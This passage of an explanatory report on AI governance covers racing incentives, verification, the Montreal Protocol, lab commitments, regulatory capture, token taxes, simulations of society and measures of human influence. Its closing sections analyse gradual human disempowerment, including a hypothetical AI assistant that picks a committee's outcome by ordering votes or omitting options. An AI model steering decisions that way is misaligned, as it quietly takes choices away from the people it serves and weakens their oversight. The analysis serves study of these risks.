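Impatience lowers δ, and so does the chance that there will be no next round. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone wins the race for good, even a perfectly patient company has a δ of 0.95, and its rivals must discover cheating within 13 months. If the chance is 20%, they have only three months. The real condition is probably stricter, because a cheater is also more likely to win.

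Penalties can make up for some delay in discovering cheating. At δ = 0.8 and k = 4, cheating yields more than cooperating, but a fine of 4.5 points on discovery would make cooperation the better choice. But harsh penalties are risky when verification is unreliable. If an honest player is falsely accused in 5% of rounds and any accusation ends cooperation, the agreement lasts 20 rounds on average.

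### Commons that communities managed

Hardin thought herdsmen would ruin a shared pasture unless they accepted some form of coercion. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom described communities that had designed their own rules and kept them for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Cows are easy to count, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine.

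Fishers at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, used to fight over the best spots. They then began drawing lots each September for starting places, and every boat moved one place along the coast each day. A crew that took the wrong place would meet the crew whose turn it was, so the fishers discovered cheating almost at once without paying an inspector.

In lasting arrangements like these, everyone knew who was entitled to use the resource, and the users could change the rules. Monitors answered to the users, and disputes were easy to settle. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, which limits the damage from a false accusation. Ostrom also described failures, such as Bodrum, another Turkish port, where trawlers, newcomers and part-time fishers competed for the same fish and never agreed on limits.

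AI development meets some of these conditions. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and those companies deal with each other year after year. But they have no agreed penalties and cannot see each other's unreleased models. Cheaper training methods could also bring in newcomers, as at Bodrum. The fishers themselves bore most of the harm from overfishing, whereas much of the harm from careless AI would fall on outsiders. Rules that suit the companies might therefore not protect anyone else.

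### Trade measures in the Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in fridges and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. A country that stayed out could go on making cheap CFCs while others protected the ozone layer for it. To reduce this advantage, the negotiators required members to stop trading CFCs with non-members and, later, to stop buying goods from them that contained CFCs, such as fridges. A non-member that could show it was keeping to the limits was exempt.

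The economist Scott Barrett has argued that trade restrictions on non-members, like those in the Montreal Protocol, can create a tipping point. Suppose a country gains 10 by staying out but loses 20 multiplied by the members' share of world trade. If members have 20% of trade, it loses 4 and stays out. If they have two-thirds, it loses about 13 and joins, which increases the loss for countries still outside. The protocol took effect only once countries with two-thirds of world CFC consumption had ratified it, and every country has now joined. Substitutes for CFCs and a fund for poorer countries also made joining cheaper.

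Verification was slow but good enough. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The six-year delay was tolerable because the ozone layer changes over decades, but it would be far too long for an AI agreement if, as in Gan's scenario, racing labs could get through the most dangerous period in 18 months.

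Access to advanced chips could be used to enforce limits on AI, as trade in fridges was used to enforce the Montreal limits, because only a few companies can make the chips. But a country that kept to the Montreal limits escaped the trade ban, whereas China faces American chip restrictions whether or not it slows its AI development. Restrictions like these may delay a rival, but they give it no reason to cooperate. The leverage may also shrink. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that China is ordering few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to develop its own.

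Secret AI development also leaves no trace that anyone can measure, unlike secret production of a gas that shows up in the atmosphere. Inspectors can look at electricity use and chip shipments, but these don't reliably show whether a data centre is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. And there is no harmless substitute that would be as profitable as a more capable model.

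### What the AI companies have promised

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to a prisoner's dilemma. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask for a slowdown now. Better tools would shorten the time before discovery, k, so that an agreement could work if people later wanted one.

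Dario Amodei went further that autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes laws to slow development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the main elements:

- Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine it, and the government could block a model it considered unsafe.
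- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- They would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

The waiting period would matter most if AI greatly accelerated research. Suppose each model helps build the next, and building one takes 120 days. A 90-day wait would cut the number of new models from about three a year to 1.7. If building one took only 30 days, the same wait would cut the number from twelve to three. A company could try to evade the rule by calling a new model an update, or by splitting a large improvement into several small ones.

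On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different limit, a cap on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The cap could rise as safeguards improve. The paper suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, or how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure generally indicates a more capable model. But companies can make a model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work on a problem, neither of which lowers its perplexity. Comparing perplexity between models also requires every company to use the same test text and adjust for differences in how their models divide it up.

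Leaders of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) had already signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no common auditor or testing method. The commitments so far differ greatly in how easily anyone could check them:

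| Who | Commitment | What others could check |
|---|---|---|
| The six signatories | Internal safety controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Whether the auditor and committee exist, but not easily how strict they are |
| Anthropic | Evaluators inside the company, and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | What the evaluators report, but not when training would otherwise have begun |
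| OpenAI | Evaluators inside the company, and publication of its perplexity figures | The figures, if outsiders can run the same test |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | Support for a global pact to keep people in control of AI | Nothing yet, because the principle sets no specific limit |

Evaluators inside a company could cut k from months to days if managers do not keep sensitive work from them. They also need to be independent. Critics object that METR, which Amodei suggested for the job, has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A company would find it harder to influence evaluators if a public body chose and paid them.

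Amodei also hopes that competition can reward caution, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This changes incentives without any agreement, but only for practices that recruits can see, so a company could adopt those and neglect the rest.

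### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of America's Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airlines in 40 years. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has accused Amodei of seeking something similar.

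When Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints the post in which he argued that the two companies lead the field and need nobody's permission. Their later conduct partly supports him. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, and Anthropic delayed its next model, though no law required either company to do so.

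A company several months ahead can accept a six-week delay much more easily than a year's delay. OpenAI complains that it makes decisions about delays without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Sacks suggested that the two companies agree not to build superintelligence, but he dismissed their concern about antitrust law. The concern is reasonable, because an agreement between rivals to hold back a product can look a lot like a cartel. Amodei therefore wants the government to host or at least permit such discussions.

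*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks objected to the November plan because, he said, large labs could absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models could not. A $5 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $10 million.

Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require continuing assessment by licensed outside organisations only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, in the newsletter amuseonx, acknowledges this but warns that if few organisations were licensed to assess models, waiting for one could work like a ban. Safety advocates also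 worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify, which exemptions could leave unassessed.

The charge of regulatory capture is therefore a good reason to look closely at who pays and who does the testing, but a rule that suits large companies can still be necessary. As of early December, VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

### What the United States and China have agreed

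When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could prevent a conflict that starts by mistake, because a government that detected a strange cyberattack could ask about it before retaliating, though it could not check whether the answer was true. The channel does not limit what either side may build. Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports.

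Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, reporting that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (cited in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate safety regulations (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026).

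TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they haven't agreed which operations count as major. Satellites can count missile silos, but human approval leaves no visible sign, and a software update could remove the need for it overnight.

The military promise may hold anyway, because neither leader wants weapons that start a war without orders. An agreement needs little verification when keeping it suits each side whatever the other does. This one would be harder to keep if automated weapons became so fast that waiting for a person meant losing the battle.

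A broader agreement to slow down has no such advantage. Trump also said that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI is "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. In the repeated game, a government that expects one winner to take everything gives little weight to later rounds, so its δ is low. Faster inspections would help, and so would evidence that a country can survive coming second.

### Keeping people in the economy and the state

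Even a successful agreement on pace would leave companies and governments with reasons to replace people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several remedies but stress that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

One option is to limit what AI may do, for example by requiring people to make critical decisions or by forbidding AI systems to own assets. Like a ban on child labour, such a rule puts no company at a disadvantage if it binds all of them. Companies could evade it by hiring someone to approve whatever the software recommends, or by putting assets in the name of a person who never makes a decision. They could also move to a country without the rule, so the limits work best where companies must obey them to sell to local customers.

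Kulveit and colleagues also want to strengthen human influence directly, through faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting and AI systems that people can understand. These changes would make it harder for officials and companies to ignore the public. If a citizens' assembly could deliver a considered judgement in a week instead of a year, a ministry would have less excuse to decide without consulting it. But the ministry could still choose the question, and it could ignore the answer unless the law required it to act on the result. A company could satisfy a rule requiring understandable AI with a simple explanation that leaves out the real reasons for a decision.

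Their most ambitious proposal is to align whole societal systems with people, so that institutions remain responsive even when they no longer need human labour. This would change what the systems reward. For instance, a government could tie ministers' budgets to a survey of how well citizens live instead of to total output. Ministers would then have a reason to improve the results by any means, including changing the survey, as the police forces in Christiano's example did with crime figures. The proposal is also the least developed, because nobody yet knows how to specify such a reward for an entire economy or culture.

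### Taxes on tokens

Language models read and write text in small pieces called *tokens*, and companies often charge by the token. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a surcharge on each sale of tokens. At a rate of 10%, a company that billed $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The country where customers use the model would collect the tax, so companies could not avoid it by moving their data centres, and countries without an AI industry would receive some of the revenue.

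Irwin and colleagues present token taxes as a kind of *robot tax*, which is meant to remove the tax advantage of replacing workers with machines. But they would tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. In the earlier example, a worker cost an employer $64,600 and an AI system cost $62,000. A 10% tax would raise the system's cost to $68,200 and make the worker cheaper. If business use is exempt, the employer still saves $2,600 by automating. The tax would mainly replace lost government revenue and do little to keep people in work.

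A token tax might preserve some of people's implicit influence, because a government that taxed consumers' purchases would benefit when they had money to spend. That incentive is weak if the money comes from the government. A state that paid someone $100 would get back only about $9 through a 10% token tax, even if the person spent it all on AI.

AI companies could evade the tax by reporting fewer tokens than they sold. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud-computing companies check the counts, since they run many of the models. If that check failed, the government could charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors could examine the model's internal operation. But the cloud company is sometimes also the AI company, and would then be checking itself. People could also pass off personal use as business use, or run a downloaded model on their own computers, where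 no sale takes place. Irwin and colleagues list self-hosted models as an unsolved problem.

### AI delegates and cheap bargaining

An AI *delegate* is a system that represents one person's interests in negotiations or politics. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that delegates could help people keep up with institutions that AI has made too fast or complex to follow. A company gains less by hiding a harmful clause in a 300-page contract if every customer's delegate reads all of it.

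Delegates could also make bargaining over externalities cheaper. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, the people affected by an activity could reach an efficient deal with whoever was responsible. Suppose noise from a data centre bothers 10,000 residents, who would each pay up to $50 a year for quiet. Quieter equipment would cost $300,000 a year, or $30 per resident. If negotiating takes $40 worth of each resident's time, they are better off putting up with the noise, but if a delegate can do it for $1, each ends up $19 better off.

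A resident could tell their delegate to claim that the noise is no problem, and then enjoy the quiet that the neighbours paid for. If enough residents did this, there would be no deal. Making bargaining easier does not remove the incentive to cheat, and delegates could make bluffing easier too. If the law gave residents a right to quiet instead, the company would have to pay them, and they would have a reason to exaggerate the harm.

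The result also depends on what people start with. Someone with no money and no legal right to quiet has nothing to offer, however good the delegate is. The delegate must also act in that person's interest, which is doubtful if the company it is negotiating with supplied it.

### The danger of a powerful enforcer

The residents could solve their problem with a rule that everyone must pay if a majority agrees, but someone would then need the power to collect the money. A global body able to stop any dangerous AI project would need to know where the advanced chips were and be able to inspect data centres and shut them down. Whoever controlled it could exempt their own projects and block their opponents'. OpenAI's statement describes commercial competition as a safeguard against concentrated power, and a strict licensing system could weaken that safeguard.

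An unrestrained race can also concentrate power, because the winner might be able to dominate everyone else. That risk has to be compared with the risk that an enforcer strong enough to stop the race takes power itself. Suppose a race has a 10% chance of ending in permanent rule by a small group. If an enforcer cut that to 3% but had a 5% chance of becoming such a group, the total risk would be about 8%, a modest improvement. If the enforcer's own chance were 9%, the total would be about 12%, and people would be safer without it. Nobody knows the real figures, but restraints on the enforcer can matter as much as its ability to stop a race.

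Törbel's villagers made their own rules, and the Montreal Protocol's members imposed the trade restrictions themselves, so neither needed an all-powerful ruler. The FRONTIER Act also divides power. The Commerce Department would license the assessors, the assessors would judge the developers, and courts could review emergency orders. But dividing power can weaken enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites but must leave punishment to others, including the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto it. An AI agreement built the same way might restrain every state except those most likely to race.

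An enforcer needs more power when violations are easier to hide. As long as the most advanced models require enormous data centres, inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of buildings and suppliers. If people could one day train a dangerous model on a few ordinary computers, stopping them might require surveillance of millions of people. This is a strong argument for reaching an agreement early, while enforcement can still be narrow. However, emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency, so a law that creates them should include an expiry date.

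## Simulating whole societies

Researchers can test policies such as a token tax or a licensing body on a simulated society before a government tries them on a real one. The results are useful only if the simulation behaves like a real society in the ways that matter.

An *agent-based model* is a computer simulation in which many actors each follow their own rules and the researcher observes the collective result. To build one, a researcher chooses the actors, what each can see, the rule each follows and which of them affect each other. The researcher runs the model many times from different starting points, because a single run could be a fluke, then changes one assumption while keeping the others fixed and compares the results with data.

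### Schelling's row of neighbours

The best-known example can be run without a computer. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) used rows of symbols and counters on a board to study how two types of people sort themselves into neighbourhoods.

Here is a smaller version, with six people of type X and six of type O in a row. Each person wants at least half of their immediate neighbours to be of their own type, so someone with two neighbours needs at least one to match, and someone at the end of the row needs their only neighbour to match. Starting from the left, each unhappy person moves to the nearest gap that would satisfy them.

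| | Row |
|---|---|
| **Start** | X O X O O X O X X O X O |
| **After one move** | O X X O O X O X X O X O |
| **After two moves** | X X O O O X O X X O X O |
| **After three moves** | X X O O O O X X X O X O |
| **After four moves** | X X O O O O X X X X O O |

Eight people are unhappy at the start, but only four have to move, because each move also changes other people's neighbours. The number of adjacent pairs of the same type rises from 2 out of 11 to 8. The arrangement XXOOXXOOXXOO would have satisfied everyone with only 6. Although nobody required it, half the people end up with no neighbour of the other type.

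The effect was stronger in Schelling's row of 70, where each person wanted at least four of their eight nearest neighbours to be of their own type. After two rounds of moves, the row had split into six clusters of about 12 people each, and 81.5% of neighbours were of the same type. Everyone would also have been satisfied if the two types had alternated along the row, with about 50% of neighbours of the same type.

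Schelling then changed one assumption at a time. When people looked at only three neighbours on each side, the row split into ten clusters of about seven. He also limited how far people could move when one type was a small minority. Those who could not reach a satisfactory place settled for a nearby one with three neighbours of their own type. Others then joined them, and everyone got the neighbourhood they wanted with less travel than if they had been free to go anywhere.

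The model shows that mild preferences can produce strong separation, but it does not show that they did so in any real city. Schelling left out organised discrimination and income differences, and accepted that both might matter more. The online notebook entry *The Schelling Model* (2012) praises the model but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation arose in America, where laws and lenders kept people apart for decades. A map of a segregated city could match the model's output even if discrimination had caused the segregation. Schelling warned that people's motives usually can't be inferred from the overall pattern. The same problem affects every agent-based model, because many sets of rules can fit the same data.

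### World3 and models of totals

*System dynamics* tracks totals and the flows that change them, without representing individuals. If a town of 1,000 people has 30 births and 10 deaths in a year, it has 1,020 people the next year. Feedback occurs when one total affects another's flows. If pollution ruins harvests and deaths rise to 40, the town shrinks to 990 instead. The earlier equations for the economy, state and culture are a small model of this type.

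The most famous example is World3, which Donella Meadows and colleagues built for *The Limits to Growth* (1972). *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) describes its main feedback loop. More food supports more people, more people raise industrial output, and output causes pollution, which reduces food production and eventually the population. Meadows and colleagues concluded that the world had to stop growing to avoid a massive loss of life.

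Several studies have found that data since 1972 support the main features of World3's predictions. This is limited evidence about the long-term outcome, because scenarios with very different endings all begin with decades of growth. In 2021, the analyst Gaya Herrington compared World3's scenarios with data and found that two fitted best. One ends in collapse and the other in a much gentler decline, so her comparison could not show which to expect.

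A model of totals would miss the clustering in Schelling's row, since it would count 35 people of each type before and after. An agent-based model can show who ends up next to whom, but it needs many more assumptions, and it can be hard to tell which of them caused the result. In World3, which models totals, a reader can trace each loop on a diagram. Totals are enough to study what share of income goes to people as a whole, but a model of whether workers could organise a strike has to represent who knows and trusts whom.

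### Project Sid

In older agent-based models, researchers had to write every rule of behaviour. With a language model, they can describe a person in words and let the model choose what that person does. These agents stand in for people, whereas other experiments study AI agents as actors in their own right. Some projects do a little of both.

One of these was *Project Sid* (2024), by the company Altera, which put between 10 and just over 1,000 agents into the video game Minecraft. Altera wanted agents that could live alongside people, and measured their progress against milestones from human history:

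- **Relationships.** Groups of 50 agents spent over four hours together and formed opinions of each other. Introverted agents ended up with fewer relationships than outgoing ones.
- **Division of labour.** In villages of 30 agents with identical personalities and goals, agents settled into roles such as farmer, miner and guard. They failed to do so when Altera removed the component that interpreted other agents' behaviour.
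- **Law.** A group of 25 agents paid about 20% of their possessions in tax, as the law required. After three anti-tax campaigners helped to bring the rate down to 5–10%, they paid 9%. When Altera blocked changes to the law, payments stayed the same, so the agents were responding to the law and not just to the campaign.
- **Culture.** In a single run with 500 agents, different towns took up different fashions, such as pranks or environmental themes. Twenty "priests" also spread a parody religion, Pastafarianism.

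The tax experiment is the most convincing of these because it had a proper comparison. The religious result is much weaker. An agent was permanently counted as a convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", so an agent that made fun of the religion would have counted, and the number of converts could not have fallen.

Runs with more than 1,000 agents overloaded the game's server and left some agents unresponsive. Altera also acknowledged that agents trained on human writing cannot show how democracy or money first arises. The agents could amend a tax law, but Altera had given them the law and the voting system.

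### From thousands of agents to a billion

Later systems are much larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes AgentSociety, in which over 10,000 agents work, travel and shop in a simulated city. It also describes OASIS, which supports up to a million agents but does not call a language model for every action.

Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, simulated how opinions spread through a network of a billion agents. They created the agents by copying each of 10,000 survey profiles about 100,000 times. A small program, trained to imitate a language model, made most of the agents' decisions. In five repeated runs, the number of agents holding each opinion varied by no more than about 0.006%. This stability is little evidence that the simulation is realistic, because Guan and colleagues checked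 the small program against a language model, not against people.

Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) created 8.3 billion descriptions of simulated people in *MatrAIx*, about one for every person on Earth. But they ran only 18,189 main trials, and the simulated people never formed a society because they answered surveys or tried out products separately.

### How well simulated people match real ones

In the most encouraging study, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and built an agent from each interview. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) explains that the agents matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, an agent that matched 68% would score 85%.

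In a harder test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of people from their answers to over 500 questions, then gave both the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Their paper, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, uses two measures. Accuracy is how close each twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 instead of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Correlation is how closely higher answers from people went with higher answers from their twins, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none.

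| What the language model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| **14 facts, such as age, income and politics** | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| **Answers to over 500 questions** | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Random answers would have scored 0.63 for accuracy, so 0.75 is less impressive than it looks. The 500 answers made the model slightly better at distinguishing between people, but hardly improved its accuracy. Other models available at the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

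Predicting groups is easier than predicting individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested a specialised system on opinion surveys. The system got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. But on new questions it did worse than two general-purpose Claude models. About 4.7% of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 3.3–3.7% for the Claude models. This matters because studying AI's effects on society will raise many questions that no past survey has asked.

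Opinions are easier to check than behaviour. Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026) reports that simulated people from the start-up Aaru closely reproduced the results of a survey by the consultancy EY, but that Aaru wrongly predicted the result of the 2024 American election. Each result on its own is weak evidence of how well the method works. Companies are selling such simulations anyway. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors valued one supplier, Simile, at $2 billion.

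### A test on the American economy

*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which households follow rules learned from American spending surveys instead of a language model's guesses. A set of economic equations turns the households' choices into national totals. The paper trains the household rules on data from 2014 to 2018 and tests them on economic data from 2020 to 2024.

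The one-year forecasts for 2024, which started from the latest data, came within 0.8% of actual output, consumption and productive capital. But economies rarely change much in a year, and assuming 2% growth would have given a figure within about 1% of actual output. Annual growth is a harder test. In a longer forecast that started in 2014, the errors for output growth between 2020 and 2024 were about the same as those of a model based on a 1999 paper, though the errors for capital growth were smaller.

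The simulation also failed to predict the slump of 2020. When Mi and colleagues added an 8% drop in working hours for that year, simulated consumption and output fell, government debt rose relative to output, and the economy recovered the next year. These changes matched the direction of real events. The model therefore seems more useful for working out the consequences of a shock than for predicting one.

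The model has a more serious weakness for studying automation. In the test data, 24.1% of households reported no hours of work, but the model predicted this for only 7.0%, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if many more people lost their jobs.

### Why realistic agents can produce unrealistic societies

Small errors in simulating individual behaviour can matter a great deal when people affect each other. Suppose each of 100 citizens will join a protest once enough others have joined. One will start alone, another needs one person to go first, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first protester brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and eventually all 100 join. If everyone needed 50 others, the average number needed would be almost the same, but nobody would start. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used an example like this in 1978 to show that similar groups can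 behave very differently.

Simulated people tend to be too alike. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers varied less than real people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 simulations. Most of the researchers had checked averages, but fewer had checked variety, and those who did usually found less than among real people. A simulation with this fault could greatly underestimate the chance of a revolt against automation, or overestimate it if the typical simulated person were too ready to protest.

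Language models may also repeat what their training text contains about people. People tend to stick with whatever option is already selected, which psychologists call the default effect. Peng and colleagues' twins showed this effect strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a new one. The agents in Guan and colleagues' simulation tended towards the view that AI automation will cause mass unemployment. This view may reflect what people have written about AI, but it is not evidence about what will happen to jobs.

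Even the layout of a prompt can change the result. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the table near the beginning. They described the same personality in plain prose, as a list or as a table. Changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, but the same change shifted another model's by only 1 point. A researcher who tried a single format could mistake a quirk of one model for a fact about society.

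*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviews the field and concludes that researchers have not tested these simulations well enough, and that language models may make testing harder because nobody can inspect their rules. Critics can read and change a hand-written rule, even if it is crude.

### When policy changes behaviour

A simulation can match past data perfectly and still wrongly predict the effects of a new policy. As the economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976, people adjust their behaviour when policy changes, so a pattern that held under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

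Suppose households save 10% of their income, partly because they fear losing their jobs. The government then promises everyone a generous income for life. A model fitted to past data would predict that households keep saving 10%, but people who feel safer may save only 5%. Household investment would then be half what the model predicted.

Economists responded to Lucas's critique by building models in which people have goals and expectations and work out what to do under each policy. Language-model agents can also react to a new policy, because researchers can describe it to them. But their reactions come from text written mostly by people who lived in societies that needed human work. Nobody has data on how voters, officials or parents behave in a society that doesn't need it.

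### Putting the economy, state and culture together

Some recent simulations model parts of the problem together. In one simulation in *Eco3S* (2026), officials set taxes and decide how much to spend on maintaining a canal. Better maintenance raises incomes in the towns, and residents' satisfaction affects the birth rate and whether people move away. The economy and the government therefore affect each other, but the only actors are officials and residents, so the simulation doesn't include AI replacing workers.

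*Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) uses five models, starting with an economy of human workers, then adding AI as an assistant and finally as an independent producer that competes for resources. But the models cover only the economy. AgentSociety simulates a wider range of social behaviour, but Lee and colleagues note that its agents have cooperative goals and live under fixed rules set by its designers. Such a simulation can produce political polarisation, but not a struggle over who makes the rules.

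None of these simulations combines an economy, a government and a culture in which AI gradually replaces people. A model that did could raise the share of work done by machines while keeping everything else fixed, first with officials who depend on residents' taxes and then with officials who don't. If public services declined only in the second case, that would suggest lost tax revenue, more than automation itself, caused the decline.

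Before anyone relied on such a model, its builders could test it on events they had not used to design it. For example, it should be able to reproduce the different paths that Oman and Equatorial Guinea took after they became oil states, or the way governments and changing attitudes eventually restrained the tobacco industry. The builders would also need to hide the names and dates, because a language model's training data probably includes what happened in both cases.

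## Measuring how much influence people retain

Suppose a town lets an AI system draw up its budget. Services improve, taxes fall, and the share of residents who say they are satisfied rises from 60% to 80%. Ten years later the residents want to spend less on roads and more on care for the elderly, but no official understands the budget well enough to change it. The residents were losing influence while output, income and satisfaction went up.

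Ordinary statistics miss this kind of relative disempowerment because they record what people receive, not whether they could have chosen something else. The chatbot ratings studied by Sharma and colleagues suggest that satisfaction is not a reliable guide either. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says losing influence could feel like a convenience or a relief.

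### Counting who can settle a decision

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) measures influence with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. In a five-seat committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition. There are ten ways to choose three of the five members, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions.

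Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. Here is what happens to the ten minimal coalitions if AI systems take over the committee's seats one at a time:

| AI seats | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

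The number and size of the minimal coalitions never change, so the shift shows only in who belongs to them. With three seats, people can still pass any motion if they all agree, but with two they need at least one AI system's vote to pass anything.

Moon and Boudreaux call this route *AI enfranchisement*. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in decisions. If the committee abolished two of its five human seats and added no AI, it would have three minimal coalitions of two people each. The coalitions would all still be human, but two people could make decisions that used to require three.

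Counting coalitions can understate AI's influence. Suppose two AI members run on the same model and always vote together. They decide the outcome whenever the three human members split two to one. If each person is equally likely to vote either way, the people are unanimous only a quarter of the time, so the AI members decide 75% of votes with 40% of the seats.

### Control of the agenda

AI can also change the outcome without holding a seat, by shaping which options people consider. Moon and Boudreaux call this *AI agenda control*. Suppose five people are choosing between a clinic, a library and a park:

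- Two prefer the clinic, then the library, then the park.
- Two prefer the library, then the park, then the clinic.
- One prefers the park, then the clinic, then the library.

The clinic beats the library by 3 votes to 2, the library beats the park by 4 to 1, and the park beats the clinic by 3 to 2. If the committee votes on two projects and then compares the winner with the third, the result depends on the order:

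| First vote | Winner | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic or library | Clinic | Park |
| Library or park | Library | Clinic |
| Clinic or park | Park | Library |

An AI assistant that sets the order can therefore pick the project. Members could vote tactically, but each project would still win under one of the three orders. If the assistant left out the clinic, the library would win, and the members might never learn that a clinic was possible. In all these cases, the committee has the same ten minimal coalitions, made up entirely of humans.

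An auditor could detect this by asking a separate team to draw up its own options for a sample of decisions, then counting how often the committee preferred an option the AI had left out.

### The end state

Today, different groups settle different questions. A jury decides a verdict, a company's board sets its dividend and a parliament votes on taxes. Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition can decide every question.

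A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, studied in Eastaugh's *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023), shows how power can shrink to one member of a group. Suppose a finite group has at least three options and uses a rule that always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences and compares any two options only by how members rank those two. Arrow proved that such a rule must make one member a dictator. Under these conditions, for any coalition, either it or everyone outside it is decisive. The members shared by two decisive coalitions are also decisive, and these overlaps keep shrinking until one member is left.

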